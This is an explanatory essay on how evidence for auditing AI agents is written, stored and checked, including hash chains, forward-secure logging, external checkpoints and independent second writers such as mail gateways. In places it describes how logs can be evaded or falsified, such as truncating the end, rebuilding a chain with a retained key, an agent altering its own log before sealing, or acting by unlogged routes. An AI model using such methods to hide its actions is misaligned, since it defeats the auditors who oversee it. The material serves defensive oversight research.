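# Who may write, change and delete the evidence used to audit AI agents

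## What an evidence writer is and why its place in the system matters

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running commands, with limited supervision. Auditors usually weren't watching when the agent acted, so they rely on the messages, tool calls and results that a program recorded during the run. An evidence writer is any person or program that creates an entry that an audit may rely on. For most agents, the main evidence writer is the software that runs the agent. Disagreements about auditing agents are largely about whether that arrangement can ever be good enough, and who else should write the evidence if it can't.

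*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. By these definitions, an agent can behave well and still be unauditable if the surrounding software doesn't keep enough trustworthy evidence of what it did.

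### One email and the parties to it

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a firm whose document agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. Suppose an employee asks this agent to send a summary to the firm's outside lawyer.

The firm is the operator, the organisation that deploys and runs the agent. The employee's request goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls tools for the model. The harness puts the request and the folder's contents into a prompt and sends it to the model provider, the company that serves the underlying model. The model returns a tool call, which is text specifying an email to send, its address and its attachment. This text has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness reads it, may ask the employee to confirm, and calls the email tool. The firm's mail gateway, the server that handles outgoing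 mail, delivers the message. The tool returns a line reporting success, and the harness adds an entry to its log with the time, the recipient and the result. Some months later, an auditor who did not witness these events asks to see the log entry.

Several of these parties handled part of the event. The provider's servers produced the request to send the email. They normally also receive the tool's report of success, but only through the harness, which passes it to the model for the next step. The gateway has a record of the delivery but not of the reason for it. Only the harness dealt directly with both the model and the email tool, so its log is the convenient one to audit, although its only evidence of the delivery was the tool's report.

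One company can also hold more than one of these roles. When an AI company runs its own agents on its own models, it is both the operator and the model provider, so the provider's copy of the traffic no longer comes from an outsider. In other deployments, the roles are divided further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and makes deployers responsible for configuring it and protecting the logs against tampering. Even a single entry in the harness's log therefore depends on one organisation's code and another's settings. Where several agents pass work to one another, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, is responsible for keeping their trails coherent.

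### From the event to the auditor

The entry about the email has some way to go before the auditor reads it, and different people can spoil it at different points.

When evidence is first written, the danger is mostly that something will be left out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) contrasts audit records, which a system must emit in a fixed and complete form, with ordinary log entries, which depend on how each piece of code was written. If a developer never wrote a logging line for refused emails, refused emails leave no entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an omission in a widely used harness, whose saved record contained nothing false but lacked a reply that the model had sent.

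A log entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so the auditor knows that something happened but cannot reconstruct what. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if a developer leaves the recipient out of the log format, auditors cannot use the log to check any rule that depends on the recipient.

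When evidence is created, the harness can also record an event that never happened, and so can the agent if its tools can write to the log file. The operator, who configures the harness, can reduce logging or turn it off.

Transport moves logs from the machine where the harness runs to wherever the operator collects them. Crashes and full buffers lose some entries on the way, and engineers add filters that drop others to save on storage costs. Anyone who controls the collecting server can change or insert entries before they reach the archive.

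Once the entry is in storage, the operator's administrators, the company that hosts the archive, and any intruder who has obtained an administrator's credentials can change or delete it. Entries can also be lost without tampering. Retention rules delete old logs on schedule, and in one of Zhao's constructed examples, a storage migration loses an hour of the log that records people's approvals. An auditor who finds no approval for an email from that hour cannot tell whether nobody approved it or the migration lost the record.

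The selection of records for an auditor probably gets less attention than it should. An auditor rarely receives the whole archive. Instead, someone runs a query, for example for the agent's external emails in March, and sends the results. In Zhao's example, the operator supplies the agent's log, the identity team exports the log of approvals, and the IT department exports the mail gateway's log. Whoever runs an export chooses the date range, accounts and fields, and can leave out an awkward email without changing or deleting any stored entry.

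The operator decides what to disclose, and its managers and lawyers can redact records, delay their release or refuse to release them. If the operator holds every copy of a log, it can also hand over a rewritten version, and an auditor who has no record from another party to compare it with has little chance of noticing.

Later stages can lose or distort the entry, but they cannot add information that was not recorded when it was created. Better storage, for example, cannot recover an email that the harness never logged. Nian and colleagues make the same point about recovery tools, which can help an investigator gather the evidence that survives across several systems but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured. This is the main reason the writer's position matters so much. A program that an email has to pass through can log it whatever the harness does.

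### Four questions about a record

Someone who calls a log "reliable" may mean any of four things:

- Integrity: nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it.
- Completeness: the record contains every relevant event.
- Truth: each entry matches what happened.
- Authorship: the auditor can identify who or what wrote each entry.

A very small log is enough to pull them apart. Suppose the firm's agent sends three emails one morning.

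| What the agent did | What the harness logged |
|---|---|
| 10:02, emailed the summary to the outside lawyer | 10:02, emailed the summary to the outside lawyer |
| 10:09, emailed the client list to a journalist | 10:09, emailed the client list to the outside lawyer |
| 10:15, emailed the summary to a competitor | no entry |

The harness then computes a hash of its two entries, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs it. The auditor recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so the record has integrity and its author is known to be the holder of the harness's key. But the record is incomplete, and one of its two entries is false. Both faults could occur without anyone lying. If the harness logs the name in the model's request and the mail tool then looks up the wrong address, the log will show the wrong recipient.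 A crash just after the third email would explain the gap.

Dai and colleagues call this kind of hash or signature a seal. They say a seal shows that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the record was true when written. They sort the ways a record can be wrong into omission, rewriting and fabrication. If any of these happens before the seal is computed, the seal will still be valid.

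Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, put this as "integrity is not coverage" and give a real example that does not involve an agent. A provider of verification infrastructure made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the readings might be partial, and 74 of those had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. A fingerprint of such a reading is correct, and anyone can sign and verify it, but it is evidence only about the first eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a scope statement to every important record, stating whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. This should help a good deal with gaps left by honest operators, but less with a dishonest operator, who can leave the missing email out of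 the scope statement too.

A complete log includes the steps that led to the final action. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the modified version on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary send from a retry that got around the policy.

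Knowing who wrote an entry is different from knowing who caused the event it records. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, one agent delegates a task to a second agent, which invokes a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. A log that holds only the second agent's call may have a clear author, but it does not show who started the chain. A signature doesn't prove who wrote an entry either, because it identifies only a key, and any program or person with access to that key can produce it.

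### Two older ideas

Long before they had agents, organisations guarded against self-interested record-keepers by separating duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone, as with a cheque that needs two signatures. International Standard on Auditing 315 (ISA 315, 2019 revision, as published by the Philippine professional regulator PRC) guides financial auditors in finding where accounts might be wrong. It describes giving different people the jobs of authorising transactions, recording them and holding the assets, so that nobody can "both perpetrate and conceal errors or fraud". The US standards agency NIST applies the idea to computer systems in the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which says that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. A harness breaks this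 rule by default because it both carries out actions and records them. An operating system's kernel, its protected core, keeps an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's transcript, by contrast, comes from the audited process itself and sits in files that the agent's own tools can modify. ISA 315 also notes that separation can be defeated if two people collude or managers override the control, so dividing duties inside a company offers little protection against the company itself.

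Financial auditors also test the books in two directions. In ISA 315, occurrence is the assertion that the recorded transactions really happened and belong to the company, and completeness is the assertion that the books contain every transaction they should. An auditor can test occurrence by starting from an entry and looking for the invoice behind it. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an independent source, such as a confirmation from a third party, and traces it into the books. The books alone are not enough for that test, because a missing entry gives the auditor nothing to start from. Similarly, asking the supposed recipient may expose an invented email, but finding an unlogged one requires a list of emails kept by someone else. Some activities have no such list. ISA 315 gives the example of a telephone company, whose calls exist in no form that an auditor can observe, so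 auditors typically test the controls over how the company captures them. Email is easier to check because it leaves through a gateway, but an agent that reads a file on its own machine may be in much the same position as the telephone company.

### Three views of what makes a record trustworthy

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own narrative withstands none, while records made under attestation, which is hardware-backed proof of which code was running, are at the top of the scale. Those records should withstand even an attempt to fabricate an entry before anyone has committed to it. Asking about the adversary is also the quickest way to distinguish between views on agent records.

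Some people want operators to protect the log they already have, using hash chains and storage that resists overwriting. This guards against an intruder or insider who wants to change an accurate log. Others want a second writer, such as the mail gateway, because the agent and its harness may get the log wrong from the start, through a bug or the agent's interference. A third group sees the operator as the adversary and wants some of the evidence kept where the operator cannot reach it, for instance with an outside witness that holds fingerprints of the log. The firm in the example could make the two logs agree, because it runs both the harness and the mail gateway.

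## The case for protecting the log the system already writes

Because the harness interacts with both the model and its tools, its log can connect an email to the request, documents and approval behind it. An operator who wants better evidence can start with this log, add detail, and use cryptography to make later tampering detectable.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes perhaps the strongest recent case for protecting the log the system already writes. Shah and Kathrotia point out that many of an agent's failures happen inside the harness, where no outside system can record them. One example is compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's prompt. Suppose the employee tells the agent at 9:00 to email nobody except the outside lawyer, and a compaction at 9:50 drops that instruction. The mail gateway can record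 an email to a competitor at 10:15, but only the harness can record that the instruction had disappeared 25 minutes earlier. Such losses are common; in one test suite they cite, compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes a record whenever information moves, for example when the agent reads a tool's output, saves something to memory or takes an action. The record holds fingerprints of what went in and what came out, the time, the permissions in force and any approval. It goes to a store that the agent cannot modify. Shah and Kathrotia injected faults into 240 multi-step runs and found that with these records they could locate the causes and catch violations that tool-call logs alone missed. The checks that needed no model took microseconds.

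Nian and colleagues also favour this position, because software that handles actions as they happen can both observe an action and create protected evidence of it. An inspection before deployment or an investigation afterwards cannot do both. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### A hash chain with four entries

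In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. Here are four entries from the firm's document agent, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What it records | Previous fingerprint, stored in this entry | Fingerprint of this whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, emailed the summary to the outside lawyer | 0000 | 7c1e |
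| 2 | 10:09, emailed the client list to a journalist | 7c1e | a90b |
| 3 | 10:12, read the client folder | a90b | 3f52 |
| 4 | 10:15, emailed the summary to a competitor | 3f52 | d846 |

The harness computes 7c1e from entry 1 and stores it in entry 2, computes a90b from entry 2 and stores it in entry 3, and so on. An auditor repeats the computation and compares each result with the value stored in the next entry.

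Suppose an administrator edits entry 2, changing "a journalist" to "the outside lawyer". Entry 2 now has a different fingerprint, say 51cc, but entry 3 still contains the old one, a90b. The auditor finds the mismatch.

If the administrator deletes entry 3 from the middle of the log, the chain breaks at entry 4. Entry 4 still contains entry 3's fingerprint, 3f52, but the entry before it is now entry 2, whose fingerprint is a90b.

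The administrator *cuts the end* of the log by deleting entry 4. Entries 1 to 3 still match, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed. Changing the text of entry 4 also goes unnoticed, because no later entry contains d846. The Aither World notes in the documentation of *awdit*, a small audit tool for agents, that someone who has just done something wrong would want to cut the end.

Even the first two changes are detectable only if the administrator is careless. Hash functions are public and the chain contains no secret, so the administrator can put 51cc into entry 3, compute entry 3's new fingerprint, put that into entry 4, and end up with a valid chain. To prevent this, the log needs either a secret that the administrator doesn't have or a copy of the last fingerprint that the administrator can't change.

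### Signatures and disappearing keys

With digital signatures, the secret is a private key. The harness signs entries with it, and anyone can check them with the matching public key, which can be given to every auditor. The private key must stay out of reach of the agent, the log's administrators and anyone else who might want to change an entry. If it is stored in a file on the harness's machine, an intruder who takes over that machine can rewrite the log and sign it again.

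A keyed hash is usually faster to compute, but the same secret key both makes and checks it. Anyone who can check the log can therefore forge it, so the operator can safely give the key only to auditors it would trust to write entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this problem by using public-key cryptography, which lets an auditor check the log without being able to forge it.

An intruder who steals an ordinary key of either kind on Friday can forge Monday's entries. Forward-secure logging prevents this by replacing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the property that audit logs need here. Their later paper, *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003), gives constructions with security proofs and applies them to access logs on machines that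 intruders might break into.

Many later systems build on the scheme of Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the full procedure. Leaving out the parts that keep the entries confidential, it works like this:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, K1.
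2. The logging machine writes entry 1, computes its place in the hash chain, and uses K1 to compute a keyed hash of that value. It stores this keyed hash, called a tag, with the entry.
3. It hashes K1 to get K2, then overwrites K1 so that no copy remains on the machine.
4. It uses K2 for entry 2, replaces it with K3, and continues in the same way.

If an intruder takes over the machine after entry 4 and finds K5, they can hash it to get K6, K7 and every later key, but they would have to reverse the hash function to get K4. They can edit entry 2 and repair the chain, but can't compute new tags for entries 2, 3 and 4. The trusted machine still has K1, so it can compute those tags and detect that the old ones no longer match.

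Only the trusted machine should keep K1. The scheme assumes that the logging machine behaves correctly at first and erases its old keys. An operator who is dishonest from the first day can save a copy of K1 and forge any entry later, so the scheme protects much better against intruders than against the operator.

Schneier and Kelsey describe other limits. After the break-in, the intruder controls what the machine writes and might add a fake attack dated hours after the real one. Cryptography also can't prevent entries from being deleted, and it reveals a deletion only once the logging machine next contacts the trusted one. And if a fast, reliable connection between the two is always available, the logging machine can simply send each entry to the trusted one as it is written. Many agents already need a network connection to reach their model, so this simpler option may often be practical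 for them, with forward security covering entries that are still waiting to be sent.

Ma and Tsudik found that the schemes of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and Holt can all miss deletions from the end of a log. Someone who breaks in after entry 4 can delete entries 3 and 4 and leave the first two with their genuine tags. Schneier and Kelsey add a closing record, so the trusted machine can detect a shortened log when that record is missing. But a log still in use has no closing record yet, so unless the trusted machine has the expected entry count, it cannot distinguish a shortened log from an intact one with few entries.

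Ma and Tsudik solve this by folding each new tag into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones. After entry 4, the machine holds one tag covering all four entries. To pass off the first two as the whole log, the intruder would need the running tag from after entry 2, which the machine has overwritten.

They also described an attack that works when an auditor checks only the newest tag. An intruder can edit old entries, repair the chain and use the current key to write a valid tag on a new entry. The auditor will then accept the whole log, although checking every tag would expose the edits.

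A single running tag shows that someone changed the log but not where. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger for operating-system events that occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag so that an auditor can narrow down which stretch of the log changed. The copy must be encrypted because an intruder who could read an old tag could delete the later entries and put that tag back.

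The same tests showed that protecting a log can cause evidence to be lost. Under heavy load, existing loggers dropped between 31% and 98% of entries, while Nitro dropped almost none. One earlier secure logger used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the program it was monitoring. An agent's tool calls are far less frequent than operating-system events, so a harness should rarely face such load. An operator still ought to measure how many entries a secure logger drops before relying on it.

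Operators do not need to write their own cryptography to do this. The widely used logging package syslog-ng has a *secure logging* module, whose documentation describes encrypting each entry with its own key, discarding that key immediately, and numbering the entries.

### Checkpoints kept elsewhere

A checkpoint is a fingerprint of the log at one moment, kept so that an auditor can detect later rewriting. For the four-entry log, it could be as short as "4 entries, d846". If someone cuts off entry 4, the log no longer has four entries. If someone edits entry 2 and repairs the rest of the chain, the last fingerprint is no longer d846.

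A checkpoint usually doesn't need to be secret, since d846 reveals almost nothing about the emails. But nobody who can change the log should be able to change or replace the checkpoint. The awdit tool keeps one in a separate file beside the log, and The Aither World warns that an attacker who can write to that disk can edit both. It suggests putting a copy on another host or posting it in a chat channel. If awdit finds no checkpoint, it gives a warning instead of a pass, since the chain might be missing its last entries.

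Checkpoints also protect against someone who deletes the entire log or starts a new chain in its place. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, the software regularly signs the log's latest fingerprint or deposits it with a separate trusted service. An intruder can still rewrite anything added since the last checkpoint, so the interval matters. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

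Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines without a central server exchange their latest fingerprints and that each record the other's in its own log as a checkpoint. If an intruder then rewrote one machine's history, the altered version would conflict with the logs of every machine with which it had recently exchanged fingerprints.

All these protections depend on having different people control the log, the key and the checkpoint. Suppose one administrator controls all three, and the checkpoint has no other copy. The administrator changes the journalist in entry 2 to the outside lawyer, recomputes the fingerprints through entry 4, signs the entries again and replaces the checkpoint. Every check the auditor repeats will pass, because each one compares two things the administrator controls. The altered log looks just as it would if the client list had really gone to the lawyer. Forward-secure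 keys don't prevent this if the administrator kept K1.

In Zhao's worked example, the agent's signed and chained log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. No outside party holds a checkpoint, so the auditor cannot rule out that someone removed an entry and rebuilt the chain.

This is also a reason to be careful with scales of log security. Nian and colleagues grade logs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and say that signatures let third parties verify a log without relying on the original system. That is true only if the operator can't use the signing key to replace old entries. A hash-chained log with a checkpoint kept at the client's office may be better evidence against the operator than a signed log whose key the operator holds.

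### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and measured a system that combines most of these devices. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes one structured entry covering the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed. The entry also identifies the documents, code and other agents involved. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

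The entries form a hash chain. The recorder groups them into batches (of 100 in the main tests) and computes a single fingerprint for each batch using a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. After each batch, it publishes a checkpoint on a public blockchain. The checkpoint is a fingerprint that covers that batch and all earlier ones.

The threat model is an adversary who takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or shows different people different versions of the history (a fork). At least one of these must survive the attack: the published checkpoints, the keys and monitoring systems of the log's verifiers, or a copy of the log made elsewhere before the takeover. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not guarantee that entries written after the takeover are true. They also explicitly do not guarantee that the log is complete, because the recorder cannot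 capture actions that bypass it.

They tested the layers on simulated workloads of 10,000 events, and attacked the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th-percentile time | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries and hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 90% | 0% |
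| Sealed batches added | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 100% | 0% |
| Published checkpoints added | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed both edits and deletions at one attack position in ten, always the final entry. Sealed batches caught these changes, but the 10,000 events divided exactly into batches of 100, so the final entry was already in a sealed batch. In normal use, the latest entries will often be in an unfinished batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over and removes entries from the end of the log, detecting the removal requires a copy on another machine.

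Protecting the log adds little delay for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model. The complete system added about 27 microseconds to the median entry, and entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes. The slowest steps came when the recorder prepared a checkpoint for publication, which it could do in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper blockchain network. They also replayed 38 events from five real coding-agent runs and found the same pattern of overhead. But fast hashing helps a forger too. At about 48 microseconds per entry, someone with the necessary access could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

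Structured entries also made the log much easier to search. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of which was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. A mature logging product would probably do better than a plain text search, so this result is better evidence for structured records than for this particular recorder.

A single log can still lose records or slow down when several programs write to it at once. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a governance system that keeps one shared append-only log. The log lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns reduced the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Agent Flight Recorder also puts its entries through a single queue, and they need a single order because each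 entry must contain the fingerprint of the one before it.

Jing's log also became slower to search as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds. Jing changed the program to read backwards from the end, which cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. The program silently skipped damaged lines, so nobody would have known about them without a separate check. A hash chain would not have fixed any of these problems, but they can all be fixed, probably with less work than building a second logging system.

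### Whether later edits are the main danger

The main objection is that sealing a log does not make its records true. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records, its hash chain still passed verification every time. Zhao supports the objection with a proof about omissions. If two versions of March differ only in one forbidden email that the harness never logged, the signed log and its checkpoints are identical in both, so an auditor cannot use them to determine which version happened.

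Defenders of this approach can reply that most disputes are about what someone did to the log after it was written. When the harness recorded the email at 10:09, nobody at the firm had a reason to lie about it. By the time the client's complaint gave anyone a reason to, the entry was already in the chain. Intruders usually have the same problem, because the log may have recorded how they got in before they gained control of it. Ma and Tsudik write that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first and will want to delete the newest entries.

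This reply is plausible, but it is based on people's motives rather than a count of actual disputes. It is strongest for administrators and intruders, who arrive after the harness has written an accurate entry. It is weaker for agents. A bug in the harness can make a record wrong from the start even if nobody has a motive to falsify it, and an agent that can influence its own log may do so before the harness seals it.

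Shah and Kathrotia reduce the second danger by having the harness's code, never the model, write each record. The harness also matches every tool result to a call it made, so text planted in a web page can't pass as a genuine result. But they leave open how to handle actions that take a path the harness doesn't log, and their design isn't meant to protect against a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store.

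The value of a protected log therefore depends on what the parties disagree about. If the firm's client suspects that someone altered the March log in April, a checkpoint that the client has held since the end of March can show whether the log changed. It can't show whether the harness failed to log one of the emails, because it covers only what the harness wrote.

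## The case for a second writer outside the agent's software

If the harness never logged an email, the auditor can learn of it only from a record kept by someone else who handled it. Zhao argues that an operator who claims an agent always followed a rule needs such a record, and that no protection for the agent's own log can replace it. Zhao starts with the operator's claim because it determines which second writer the auditor needs.

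### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things before the audit reaches any verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for getting from those records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test even before anyone examines the logs. Zhao adapted the test from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Agreeing on the rule first also makes it harder for either side to choose a convenient standard of proof once they know what the logs contain.

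In Zhao's example, the firm with the document agent states that "a person approves every external email". The statement omits the policy version, period, record and writer. Zhao rewrites it to say that each time the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March, the email complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so the person can approve a batch. Zhao prefers this because confirming every email may lead people to trust the agent too readily.

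The new claim is easier to check but narrower. It could still be true if the agent pasted a client list into the body of an email with no attachment. A client who reads that an auditor supported the claim should therefore also read what the claim covers.

An audit of such a claim can end in one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record. If the alleged breach is an absence, such as a grant nobody approved, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period to establish the breach.

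### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao's proofs use a simple model. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out actions but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. Zhao also assumes that if an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account holder gave it.

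Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a second version of March, it sends the same two emails and a third without a grant, but logs only the first two. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both versions. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

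Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the two logged entries, which are the same in both versions of March.

Even if its agent broke no rule all month, an honest firm can't prove that from the agent's log, because one unlogged breach would have left the log unchanged. Similarly, if only the harness recorded that somebody clicked "yes", the same record could exist even if nobody had. P-7 therefore needs an independent record of approvals as well as an independent list of emails.

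An auditor can distinguish the two versions of March using the mail gateway's log, which contains the third email only in the bad version. The log doesn't show whether anyone approved that email. But if the authorisation server's log is complete and contains no grant for it, that one email proves the claim false, even if most other records from March are missing. To support the claim, the auditor must match every email to a grant and have evidence that no email could have gone unrecorded.

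Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an entry is questionable, since Dai and colleagues count fabrication among the ways a record can be wrong. But the impossibility results hold as long as the party can omit entries, and a party that can also fabricate them is no easier to audit. The assumption matters when an auditor uses the agent's own entry to show that the agent, and not a person with the same account, sent an offending email. An operator is unlikely to invent evidence against itself, although a faulty harness could do so by accident.

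### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao constructed a set of records, without running an agent, to show how the verdicts work. In this example, the agent writes its own log, though in most real deployments the harness would do this. The authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

| State | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict |
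|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not available; the auditor has only the agent's configuration | Not available | Not available | Claim undecidable |
| B | An email that names a grant | A person approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash | This email complied |
| C | An email with a confirmation in the chat interface but no grant | Complete, with no grant covering the email | Delivery to an external address, with a matching hash | This email broke the policy; claim contradicted |
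| D | An email with no grant and no identifier linking it to other records | Lost for that hour | Cannot show whether a person approved a grant | Undecidable for this email |
| E | Three emails, with valid signatures and an intact chain | No grant for the fourth email | Four emails from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In State A, the configuration lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor can criticise that setting but cannot tell from it what the agent did in March.

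In State B, the authorisation server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. All three records show the same recipient and attachment. This settles the question for one email, but the auditor would still have to match every other delivery in March to a grant.

State C contradicts the claim, even though the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, because P-7 requires a grant. Zhao takes the distinction between a confirmation and a grant from a draft standard that began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). Under the July text at the internet standards body IETF (2026), an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient and must tie it to a grant from the authorisation server. The user may still have intended to send the email, but none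 of the three logs could show what the user intended or understood.

In State D, the missing approval may have been in the hour of records lost in the storage migration. Zhao would have the auditor report that loss as a record-keeping failure, not as a breach of P-7.

The agent may have sent the fourth email in State E by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded the agent as the program that sent the email, the missing grant would have contradicted the claim (assuming again that the grant log was complete).

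In D and E, poor records may have spared the firm a worse verdict. An operator that expects an audit to go badly therefore has some reason to let people share the agent's account and to be careless with its logs. Reporting lost records separately gives it a reason to avoid both, but probably a weak one unless clients or regulators also treat "undecidable" as a bad result. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a question.

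### Where a second writer could sit

In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, the harness was the only writer. Zhao suggests official guidance under which each deployer would name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's log. The table lists several places to put a second writer, with the agent and the harness included for comparison.

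| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own account of its actions and reasons | Whatever it omits or gets wrong | The operator, and sometimes the author of text that the agent reads |
| The harness | Prompts, tool calls, results, and confirmations in its own interface | What a command does once it is running | The operator |
| A tool gateway | Calls that pass through it, including refused ones | Calls by another route, and much of the context behind a call | Usually the operator, ideally through a different team |
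| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The request behind these events, and events on other machines | The machine's administrator |
| The receiving service | The request as it arrived and what the service did with it | Anything the agent did elsewhere | The company that runs the service |
| The model provider | The prompts it received and the replies it returned | Whether the harness acted on a reply | The provider, which may also be the operator |

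A tool gateway is the natural second writer for many claims about an agent's actions, because it can record a message's recipient and attachment when the agent tries to send it. It provides less evidence of who was behind the request. Nian and colleagues found that software checking tool calls before they ran could identify the immediate caller and the session, but not the full chain of people and agents who had delegated the task.

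When the agent can run commands, the operating system is a better place for the second writer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose harness records that it ran a script successfully, while a system monitor records a shell writing to a file. An auditor can't tell from either record alone whether the write was part of the task. The AgentSight tool records both the system events and the agent's traffic with the model, which it reads unencrypted on the agent's machine. It then links the two by tracing which program started which, comparing times and matching details such as filenames. Running it slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

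These links can break when there is a delay. Suppose an agent schedules a script to run overnight and then shuts down. The harness can record the scheduling but not the run. The operating system can record the run, but the system's scheduler started the script, so the script isn't in the agent's family of programs. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by attaching a label to each file the agent writes and passing the label to any program that later opens the file. They have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread.

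Neither approach can show what a remote service did with a request. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, and the user needs records from all three to find out which was at fault. The service should record the request it received, not the agent's account of it.

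Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent and its operator couldn't forge these receipts without the service's key. But an agent that edits a local file produces no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Whoever answers the owner's query can also leave out receipts, for example by returning ten when the log contains twenty. The scheme depends on services volunteering to take part, and Figuera reported in May 2026 that none had.

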